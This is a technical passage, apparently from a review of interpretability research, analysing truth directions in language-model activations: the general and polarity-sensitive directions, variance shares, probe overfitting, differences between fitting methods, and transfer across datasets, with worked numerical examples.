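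activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The affirmative and negated versions of a topic each have their own average. The plain difference between sentences with and without "not" is therefore part of μ and has no influence on t_P.

The product τ·p is the truth value of the sentence with "not" deleted. For example, "Paris is not in Italy" is true (τ = 1) and negated (p = −1), so τ·p is −1, and "Paris is in Italy" is false. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". Close association would show up along this direction.

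Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares, which means choosing the t_G and t_P that minimise the squared distance between the real activations and the equation's approximations. When the datasets are equally large and half of each is true, the solution needs only averages. Take half the gap between the average true and average false activation, once for affirmative statements (t_A) and once for negated ones (t_N). Then

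t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

They used six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements, each with affirmative and negated statements. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the general direction, t_G, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. When they fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth, the general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar plane in the base version of the same model and in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

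Within a single topic, this result is partly guaranteed. After we subtract the averages, each polarity has one direction that runs from its false statements to its true ones, and any two directions lie in a plane. Nearly the same plane also works for every topic, which was not guaranteed, because six topics with two polarities each could have needed twelve directions.

The general direction is also less complete than an AUROC of 0.98 suggests, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the cut-off is placed. TTPD, the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built, misclassified about 200 false statements about cities and no true ones, although t_G separated true from false perfectly. The cut-off TTPD had learned from other topics was in the wrong place, even though it adjusts for whether a sentence looks affirmative or negated. In Gemma-7B, the general direction left out useful information, and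 Bürger and colleagues note that using t_P as well would have allowed much higher accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose the two directions are at right angles, with length g for the general one and h for the polarity-sensitive one. Leaving out noise and subtracting the averages, the four kinds of statement lie at

- true affirmative: (g, h)
- false affirmative: (−g, −h)
- true negated: (g, −h)
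- false negated: (−g, h)

A mean-difference probe fitted to the affirmative statements points along (g, h). It gives a true affirmative statement a score of g² + h² and a true negated statement a score of g² − h². False statements get the same scores with the sign reversed. The probe's performance on negated statements therefore depends only on whether g is larger than h.

| Lengths (g, h) | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated | AUROC on negated | Angle between t_A and t_N |
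|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (chance) | 90° |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 0 (inverted) | 127° |
| (2, 1) | 5 | −5 | 3 | −3 | 1 (correct) | 53° |

In all three cases, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly, and the general direction would classify every statement correctly. So when a probe fails on negations, the model may still have a general truth direction, along with a polarity-sensitive direction that is at least as long.

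Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a real case that lies between the (1, 1) and (1, 2) rows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated statements. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. In the worked example this cosine equals (g² − h²)/(g² + h²), which would make the polarity-sensitive direction about 1.6 times as long as the general one. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its polarity figures come from a single model, but they fit the two-direction model well.

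The example also helps with a dispute about what caused the original failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By this measure, the probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the models, not the probing method, and that some models have no consistent truth direction.

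They have good evidence that the model matters, since the choice of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models. But their other conclusion doesn't follow, because in the worked example an AUROC above 0.5 shows only that g is larger than h. A model with g = 1 and h = 2 fails the test even though it has a good general direction, and Vicidomini's Qwen model would fail it too.

Bao and colleagues also tested each model at only one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes fitted to affirmative statements give reversed answers on negated statements in some early layers and correct answers in later ones. They regard the two-direction plane as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

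### Training on statements and their opposites

If we fit the probe to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive parts cancel in the averages. The average true statement is then at (g, 0) and the average false one at (−g, 0), so the probe points along the general direction and classifies every statement correctly, however large h is.

The balance between affirmative and negated statements in the training set also matters. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, the mean-difference probe points along (g, (2q − 1)h), and a true negated statement scores g² − (2q − 1)h². With g = 1 and h = 2, this score is positive only if q is below 62.5 percent. A probe trained on a set that is two-thirds affirmative would therefore still score true negated statements below false ones.

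This may help explain why extra training improved Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. For the test on negated facts, they trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so negations made up about 3 percent of the data. The calculation doesn't carry over exactly, because their probes were neural networks and did rise slightly above chance. But with so few negations, a probe can fit nearly all of its training data using a feature that works only on affirmative statements. Their second test is therefore weaker evidence against a representation of truth than it appears.

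Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of training probes on opposites. Adding negated statements to the training data about cities improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind resembles most of the test data. This suggests that opposites help by cancelling a rival feature, as the two-direction model predicts, and not just by exposing the probe to the word "not". The gain was only in classification. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements reduced the direction's effect on the model's answers.

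Bürger and colleagues found that a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations was also better than one fitted to affirmative statements alone at separating true from false when statements were joined by "and" or "or". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) later reported that probes fitted to both polarities carried over to fourteen new datasets, which included "and" and "or" statements and open-domain facts. In Gemma-2-9B, though, only TTPD gave a clean signal, while the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression varied widely between layers.

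Methods without labels can get the same cancellation from contrast pairs, but only if the two statements differ only by the word "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" make the same claim once "not" is deleted, so they share the polarity-sensitive part. Subtracting the second from the first gives (g, h) − (−g, h) = (2g, 0), which leaves only the general direction. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" differ in a content word, so their difference is (2g, 2h). For the negated versions, the true statement minus the false one is (2g, −2h). If we mix affirmative and negated pairs of this kind, both directions remain, and the methods find the longer one first.

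Vicidomini ran this second kind of analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The main direction of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. A researcher who used it as a truth direction would classify affirmative statements correctly but would label true negated statements false and false ones true.

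Pairs of a statement and its negation worked better for Bürger and colleagues. Their CCS probes averaged 84.8 percent accuracy on topics left out of the training, compared with 94.6 percent for logistic regression with labels. The CCS results also varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points against 0.7 for logistic regression. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes used the same kind of pair but stayed near chance, so good pairs are not enough to make CCS accurate.

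### One concept of truth or several features

A direction that separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, can't be tracking close association, because adding "not" doesn't change the association. It also can't be tracking "true and contains no negation", which is false of every negated sentence and so can't separate the true ones from the false ones. But it could still be tracking what is commonly believed rather than truth, because people who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it is not in Italy.

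The result also doesn't show that the general direction is a single feature. A model could have two unrelated features, one that marks truth in affirmative statements and is zero for negated ones, and another that does the reverse. With one axis for each feature, true affirmative statements lie at (1, 0) and true negated ones at (0, 1), while false ones lie at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The diagonal between the axes then scores every true statement as positive and every false one as negative. Least squares would yield a perfect general truth direction, even though the model had no general concept of truth. Apart from scale, this is the (1, 1) case with the axes turned by 45 degrees, so we can't distinguish the two descriptions using only these two kinds of statements.

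Other kinds of statement can help show whether a model has one general truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated sentences. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false number comparisons separate along the general direction (t_G) but not along the polarity-sensitive one (t_P). These comparisons are grammatically affirmative, so they should separate along both if the model had one truth feature for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues give this as their reason for describing the plane by t_G and t_P instead of by the affirmative and negated truth directions, t_A and t_N. The result is some of the best evidence that the general direction is more than an average of two narrow ones, although it comes from just two datasets.

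In a forum comment, Kretschmar asked whether the general direction might still be a mixture of other features. One such feature might match truth in English sentences and reverse in French ones. A probe fitted to English statements could not separate this feature from truth, and might then fail on French. Bürger and colleagues found that their English-trained classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations. That makes a reversal between languages unlikely, but the same problem can arise with any property that stays constant in the training data.

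Two directions may also be too few. After removing the plane they span from the training activations, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction that did so failed on other topics. When they added "and" statements to the training data, they found a direction that worked on "and" and "or" statements about other topics, so some truth-related structure outside the plane isn't specific to one topic. They therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

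## Rank and share of variance in labelled true and false statements

For the same model and layer, Bürger and colleagues give two figures, more than 60 percent and about 10 percent, for the share of variance that their two truth directions account for. Both can be correct because they are shares of different totals.

### Three totals

Studies of true and false statements use three totals:

- Raw activations. The total is the variance of all the activations around their mean, so it includes topic, wording and everything else that differs between statements.
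- Pair differences. Whatever the two members of a pair have in common cancels, and the total covers only what is left.
- Class averages. The researcher centres each dataset, averages its true activations and its false ones, and takes the variance among these averages. Differences between one true statement and another no longer count.

In the toy model, with truth at ±1 and topic at ±3, truth's share of the variance depends on which total we divide by. For the class averages, suppose we centre each topic on its own, then average 1,000 true statements about it and, separately, 1,000 false ones. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with truth at ±0.1.

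| Total | Share of the truth axis, truth at ±1 | Share of the truth axis, truth at ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 9% | 0.2% |
| Pair differences | 67% | 3% |
| Class averages | over 99.9% | 95% |

When truth becomes ten times weaker, its share of the raw variance falls by a factor of about 46, but its share of the variance in class averages barely changes. A high share of the variance in class averages therefore mainly shows that different topics have a truth direction in common, and is not evidence that truth is large compared with topic or noise.

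### Templates and the top two components

Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on the raw activations of one curated dataset at a time and plotted each statement along the top two principal components. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the 13B model, the first component from the dataset of statements about cities also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some whose statements don't follow a template.

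These plots give evidence about truth's rank but not its share of variance, because they don't include percentages. They show that truth is in the top two directions, which is a weaker claim than that it is first. When the points are coloured by label, we can see a dividing line at any angle in the plot, but a researcher without labels would have to find that line some other way.

A template makes this result more likely because it keeps most other things constant. Every statement about cities has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", so grammar and topic hardly vary. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so neither the city nor the country alone predicts the label.

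The names still vary, but their variance is spread over many directions. Suppose we replace topic in the toy model with 50 equally common cities. Each city has its own axis, with a value of 3 for statements about that city and 0 for the rest. Together the cities contribute a variance of 8.82, nearly as much as topic did, but no single direction among them has more than 0.19. Truth has a variance of 1.01, so it moves from second component to first, though its share of the total is still about 9 percent. Truth can therefore rank first in a template dataset without having more variance than it does elsewhere.

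One common word can account for more variance than truth does. If a fifth of the statements ended in the same word, and that word had its own axis with a value of 3, the axis would have a variance of 9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.44. This may be why word identity, such as a final "China", sometimes dominated the top components when Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the full stop. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether a statement contained "eighty", even when they read the full stop.

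### Shares of the raw variance

Bürger and colleagues found that two directions together account for about 10 percent of the variance in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's raw activations on affirmative and negated statements about six topics. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two average directions would account for about 0.05 percent. The two directions' share is about 200 times that, but the other 90 percent of the variance lies in other directions.

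Poulis and colleagues found much smaller shares for a single truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 25 of 32. For arithmetic with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the truth direction accounted for 1.01 percent of the variance, and the largest direction at right angles to it accounted for 32.56 percent. With two operations, the figures were 0.67 and 35.95 percent. It isn't clear what the larger direction encodes. It may be the size of the numbers, which also dominated Marks and Tegmark's plots until they narrowed the range.

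The truth directions here come from logistic regression, which tilts them away from features that interfere with the classification. High-variance features interfere most, so a mean-difference direction might account for a larger share of the variance. The share also doesn't track how well true and false statements separate. They form distinct groups for one operation and are mixed together for two, but the share falls only from 1.01 to 0.67 percent. Much of the variance along a fitted truth direction can therefore be unrelated to truth.

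The largest component may reflect the length of the activation vector rather than the content of the statement. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 prompts asking whether a statement was coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At layer 12, the first component held 92.2 percent of the raw variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. After Lee scaled all the vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1 percent. A probe trained on labels at that layer could still tell coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where chance is 0.5.

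Lee's labels concern coherence, not truth, and 85 prompts is a small sample. But variation in vector length would inflate the total variance in a truth dataset in the same way. Removing a component that held 92.2 percent of the variance would make every other component's share almost 13 times larger. Two studies could therefore report very different shares for the same truth direction because only one normalised its activations.

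### Averages of true and false statements

The higher figure from Bürger and colleagues, about 60 percent, is the first principal component's share of the variance among class averages. They had twelve averages from six datasets of affirmative statements, one for the true statements and one for the false statements on each topic. They wanted to know how many directions truth takes up, and averaging suits that question because it removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.

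It helps to know what this number would be if the topics had nothing in common. Each dataset is half true and half false, so after centring, its two averages are exact opposites. The twelve points therefore lie on only six lines through the origin. If the lines were all at right angles and the averages equally far from the origin, every component would hold a sixth of the variance, or 17 percent. If all the lines coincided, the first component would hold 100 percent. More generally, when every pair of topics has the same cosine similarity c, the first component holds

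(1 + 5c)/6

of the variance. A share of 60 percent then means that c is about 0.52, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. On this simplified picture, the topics have a truth direction in common, but each also has a large part of its own.

With negated statements added, the first two components together explained more than 60 percent of the variance. The first was close to the general truth direction (cosine similarity 0.98) and the second to the polarity-sensitive direction (0.97). Bürger and colleagues then added "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations, and no third component stood out.

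This is good evidence that the two directions recur across many kinds of statement, but not that they are prominent in the activations of individual statements, because the averages leave out all variation within a class. Computing the averages also requires knowing which statements are true, so a method without labels can't use them.

### The leading direction of true/false differences

In the July 2026 preprint that supplied the previous section's polarity figures, Vicidomini used pairs of true and false sentences that differ in one content word, such as "star" versus "planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's activation from the true one's, and these differences form the rows of a matrix D. The truth axis is the first right singular vector of D, the direction along which the rows have the largest sum of squared scores.

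This is close to PCA but doesn't subtract the mean, which can change the result here. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first coordinate is truth. The squares add up to 8 for truth and 2 for the other axis, so the first singular direction is truth. PCA would subtract the mean, (2, 0), leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), and return the other axis. Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its difference to (−2, 1). The sums of squares and the first singular direction stay the same, but PCA now returns truth.

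Vicidomini proves that the direction doesn't depend on which member of each pair counts as true. The right singular vectors depend on D only through DᵀD, which is the sum of ddᵀ over all the differences d. Swapping the two members of a pair changes d to −d, which leaves the sum unchanged because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. The researcher still needs to know the facts to write the pairs, fix the sign and choose the layer.

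The full stop serves as a control. Both sentences end in the same token, so their activations at that position are identical before the first layer, and the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Any later difference must have come from earlier words in the sentence. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, which differs between the two sentences. The AUROC before the first layer then averaged 0.534 over six models, and the axis turned by more than 60 degrees. Measurements taken without the full stop therefore partly reflect the identity of the answer word.

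For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared the axis with a logistic-regression probe fitted to the full activations using labels, and tested on pairs left out of the fitting. CounterFact is a collection of factual statements, many of them obscure, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Statements | Pairs | AUROC of the axis | AUROC of the full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
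| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Picking the best of 29 layers would make even a useless axis look better than chance. To measure this effect, Vicidomini repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of layer, with true and false swapped at random within the pairs each time. On the common facts, the swapped runs had an average AUROC of 0.588, and none reached 0.938. That gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, which is the same for the other two rows of the table.

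The permutation test rules out luck in the choice of layer, but it doesn't rule out a feature that correlates with truth, because random swaps break that correlation too. Text likelihood is an obvious candidate for such a feature. The model completes the common facts correctly by itself, so the true sentences are also likely text.

Vicidomini interprets the table as showing that truth is concentrated in one direction when the model knows the facts and more spread out when it doesn't. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 32 percent of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, and separation is lower on that dataset. But the claim about concentration depends on the gap between the axis and the full probe. That gap grows by only 0.011 from the common facts to CounterFact, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.022 reported in the preprint for one AUROC with 250 pairs.

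According to Vicidomini, the gap shrinks within each model family as the share of known facts rises. In the table of 14 models, this holds for the two Llama-3.2 models but not for Gemma or Granite. The share of known facts was 36 percent for the base version of Gemma-2-2B, with a gap of 0.098, and 34 percent for the chat version, with a gap of 0.007. For the two Granite models, the shares were 26 and 34 percent and the gaps were 0.144 and 0.150. The full probe outperformed the leading direction in all 14 models, so that direction never captured all the information a linear probe could use.

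The effect of mixing datasets is much larger than the sampling error. On the mixture, the full probe does almost as well as on CounterFact alone, but the axis scores 0.154 lower. One likely reason is that a single axis has to fit several kinds of fact whose truth directions differ. In an earlier analysis, Vicidomini pooled eight kinds of fact in a Qwen model, and the leading direction was almost identical (cosine 0.99) to the axis for one of them, which continent a place is on. That axis pointed the opposite way from those for facts about languages. This analysis left out the full stop, so its numbers aren't comparable with the table, but it illustrates the general risk that the kind of fact with the largest and most consistent differences can dominate the leading direction.

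Negation has a similar effect. In Vicidomini's mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction was close to the polarity-sensitive truth direction, not the general one. The two-direction model predicts this from the measured cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions, which was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, the general direction accounts for (1 − 0.415)/2, or 29 percent, of the truth-related part of the differences, and the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for the other 71 percent.

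The general direction came first in the class averages of Bürger and colleagues. In the two-direction model, the longer direction ranks first with either total, so using a different total can't explain the reversal. The general direction was probably the longer one in LLaMA3-8B at layer 12 and the shorter one in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 15. All of Vicidomini's models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the preprint doesn't show which order is typical of larger models.

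### Truth among all features

The datasets consist of short factual statements, usually half of them false, so none of these measurements shows how truth ranks among everything a model represents. The variance due to truth is largest when half the statements are true. If 95 percent of the statements in the toy model were true, that variance would fall from 1 to 0.19, and the truth axis's share of the raw variance would fall from 9 to 2 percent. Ordinary text isn't evenly split between true and false statements, so truth may be less prominent there than in any of the datasets above.

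A sparse autoencoder might allow a broader ranking. It expresses each activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list learned from a large amount of text. Lee used one with 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active per prompt, but selected features by how strongly they responded to one of the four labels. This method identifies features that track a label but doesn't measure how large they are compared with the rest.

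*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) deals more directly with truth. The experiment prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is factually correct, records the autoencoder features just before the model answers, and uses labels to fit a logistic regression that favours using few features. Before fitting, it rescales every feature to the same spread, which is sensible for classification but removes the differences in size needed to rank the features.

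Features that are active on a large share of text may also be prominent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these features have a recognisable function, and described them as structural, semantic or related to the model's output. These categories are too broad to show where truth would rank.

No published study appears to rank truth among all the features of a sparse autoencoder, or among all the principal components of activations on ordinary text. To do so, a researcher would have to measure how much variance each feature contributes over a broad sample of text and then test which features separate true statements from false ones. Even then, the autoencoder might split truth into separate features for different topics, each ranking lower than a single truth direction would.

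## Labelled probes within one dataset and across datasets

Labelled probes can find truth even when it accounts for only 1 percent of the variance in the activations, so they are the best way to learn how much truth-related information the activations hold. But activations have thousands of dimensions, while many truth datasets have only a few hundred or a few thousand statements, so a probe can fit almost any labels and appear to find something that isn't there.

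### Why a perfect fit proves little

The dataset of negated Spanish translations that Marks and Tegmark built has 354 statements, and an activation in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 entries. To classify all the statements correctly, it is enough for a linear probe to have a direction θ and an offset b that satisfy

θ·x + b = +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one

where x is the statement's activation. This gives 354 equations in 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels as long as the activations are in general position, meaning that none of them is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). If we labelled the statements by flipping a coin, some linear probe would still get all 354 right.

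A probe is guaranteed to fit any labels perfectly on a dataset of up to 4,097 statements. With random labels, the chance of a perfect fit stays above one half until about 8,200 statements. A probe could therefore fit the 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y" perfectly even if their labels were random, but the 31,960 statements from CounterFact are too many for that.

Mean-difference probes overfit too, even though they don't search for the best fit. Suppose the activations are pure noise, equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions, and we randomly label half of 354 activations true and the rest false. The averages of the two groups then differ by chance, by about 2√(4096/354), or 6.8, standard deviations along the line between them. The AUROC is above 0.99999 on the fitting data and 0.5 on new data. Real activations are concentrated in fewer dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum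 Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Using 100 instead of 4,096 in the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.77 on the fitting data, still well above the 0.5 expected on new data.

Testing on held-out statements reveals this overfitting, because memorised labels don't help a probe classify new statements. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test, because it also detects probes that rely on features specific to one topic.

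Shuffling the labels, as Vicidomini did, tests the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. One shuffle isn't enough, because a useless probe's AUROC varies by chance. With 71 held-out statements, a fifth of the 354, its standard deviation is about 0.07, so a score of 0.6 would not be unusual.

As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, fitted four kinds of probe to 70 percent of a dataset about animals and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training, but as in Vicidomini's test, this could be a correlate of truth such as text likelihood.

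### How the fitting method chooses the direction

Logistic regression and the mean-difference method can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose truth moves an activation by ±1 along the horizontal axis of a plane, and another feature, independent of truth, moves it by ±3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The slanted feature averages out within each class, so the mean-difference probe points exactly along the truth axis, (1, 0). But the feature still shifts individual scores on that axis by ±1.8. True statements score 2.8 or −0.8, false ones score 0.8 or −2.8, and the AUROC is only 0.75. Logistic regression tilts the probe by 37 degrees to (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the slanted feature. Truth then shifts the score by only ±0.8, but the only other influence on the score is noise, so the probe separates true statements from false ones almost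 perfectly.

Suppose that in a new dataset the slanted feature is constant and a different feature moves activations by ±3 along the vertical axis. The mean-difference probe's output doesn't depend on that axis, but the tilted probe's output shifts by ±1.8.

| Probe | Direction | AUROC on the original dataset | AUROC on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.75 | almost exactly 1 |
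| Logistic regression | (0.8, −0.6) | almost exactly 1 | 0.75 |

Logistic regression thus avoids the interference in its training data but sometimes introduces new interference on other data. Marks and Tegmark handle this by using two versions of their probe. They score statements from the training dataset by Σ⁻¹θ and statements from other datasets by θ alone, where θ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. They prove that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression on unlimited data also finds Σ⁻¹θ.

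Most implementations of logistic regression penalize large weights. As the penalty grows, logistic regression on balanced classes approaches the mean-difference direction, so two studies that use logistic regression with different penalties can get different directions.

Neither mean-difference probes nor logistic regression did consistently better in transfer tests. Mean-difference probes did worse on LLaMA-2-7B and about equally well on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Ying and colleagues compared both methods on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and chose logistic regression because it transferred better between their datasets.

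### Separation within a dataset

Labelled probes usually do very well on held-out statements from the training dataset. Ying and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.95 for Llama-3.3-70B on every dataset they used, from definitions to ethical judgments.

In the same activations, a direction with low variance separates true from false statements well. When Ying and colleagues plotted the activations along the components with the highest variance, true and false statements were mixed together. Marks and Tegmark's plots did show separation, probably because their statements followed templates, whereas Ying and colleagues' datasets vary in wording and subject.

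Rewording statements can make the true and false ones harder to separate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets in ways meant to preserve their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and flipped the labels. They refitted the probes on the altered text, so a probe's failure to transfer can't explain a lower AUROC.

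In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both linear and nonlinear probes started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true/false statements, but their AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. Average perplexity is exp(−average log probability per token), so it is higher for text that the model assigns lower probability. The nonlinear probe's AUROC also fell with rising perplexity on TruthfulQA and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU.

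The size of the decline is hard to state. Haller and colleagues summarise it as a standardised slope, which ranges from −0.43 to −1.76 across the four datasets. A slope standardised on its own data points equals the correlation and can't go below −1, so the value of −1.76 must use some other scale, and we can't convert it into a loss of AUROC. The paper also gives a slope of −0.53 for what appears to be the same probe, model and dataset (MMLU).

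Other comparisons don't depend on the scale. The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model answered correctly (−0.67) as for all questions (−0.53), so a lack of knowledge about the original facts doesn't explain the decline. Translation barely raised perplexity, but relative to that rise it lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. With a nonlinear probe, negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC, as we would expect if affirmative and negated statements each have a direction that separates true from false.

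Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is tied to familiar phrasing. The result for typos could have a narrower explanation. If noise garbles the name of a city, the model may not recognise the city and so cannot judge the statement. Machine translation can also garble the word that makes a statement true. The translation result is still hard to reconcile with that of Bürger and colleagues, whose English-trained classifier lost only a few percentage points on German. The two studies used different languages, models and probes, so it is unclear which difference matters.

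### Statements that are neither true nor false

A linear probe gives every text a score, even when the model has no information about whether the text is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and ran the tests on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

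The researchers fitted three kinds of probe, including the mean-difference probe, to only the true and false statements. A calibration step called conformal prediction then turned each score into a set of plausible labels. If the set contained exactly one label, the prediction counted as confident. Otherwise, the statement counted as "neither". The probes often gave the invented statements a confident label of true or false.

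This is a serious problem for using such a probe as a lie detector, but it is weak evidence against a truth direction. Fitting the probe does not constrain how it scores unfamiliar names. If those names shift activations in a new way, the shift will usually have a component along the probe's direction.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad go further and argue that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. They fitted one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. If the two probes' directions were exact opposites, their cosine similarity would be −1, but it was noticeably closer to zero.

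An example shows why this doesn't follow. Let the horizontal axis be truth and the vertical axis be familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). True and false statements are exact opposites on the truth axis. A probe for true statements that subtracts the average of the rest from the average true statement has direction (1.5, 1), and the equivalent probe for false statements has direction (−1.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38 rather than −1, because both probes must also exclude the invented statements. The probes in the study were support vector machines, not mean differences, but they had to exclude the invented statements too.

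The study also found that the three probes transferred poorly between cities, medicines and word meanings. But it scored them on all three labels, so misjudging invented statements lowers a probe's score even if it separates true from false statements well.

### Transfer from 2022 to 2025

In the earliest large transfer test, Burns and colleagues fitted CCS without labels to each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. Probes fitted to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2 percent that CCS averaged when fitted and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers differ more sharply on easy tasks such as reviews, which makes the direction easier to find. However, they chose the direction's sign on each test set, so a direction that reversed between datasets would score as well as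 one that carried over.

Marks and Tegmark's probes had a fixed sign. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes fitted to "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations correctly, whichever fitting method they used. The two topics have almost no words in common, so this is some of the strongest evidence for a shared direction. The test is easier than it sounds, though, because Marks and Tegmark centred each test set, which puts the cut-off in a good place when half the statements are true, and because true translations are much more probable as text than false ones.

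In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first describe an unsuccessful attempt in which they fitted probes to TruthfulQA and tested them on that dataset and eight others. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, and guessing would get 50.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
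| Mean-difference probe | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The fine-tuned model is the most informative comparison because fine-tuning can change every weight in the network and so isn't limited to one direction. It still dropped to near chance, which suggests that TruthfulQA is too narrow a training set to single out truth, whatever the method.

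Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and fitted a probe to 14 of them. On the three tasks left out (sentence completion, summarisation and short factual questions), the probe reached about 70 percent accuracy. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and about ten examples from each were enough.

That is well above chance, but the probe combines the outputs of selected attention heads (parts of a layer that pass information between token positions) from many layers, so it doesn't show that one direction at one layer works for every task. For many datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the wrong answers. If these answers differ in style from the right ones, the probe could separate them by style across tasks without tracking truth.

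Results in 2025 were mixed. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, and on three topics the results were clearly better for "and" than for "or". The training data already contained the facts in the joined statements, so this tested logic rather than new knowledge. The same probes also generalized to multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

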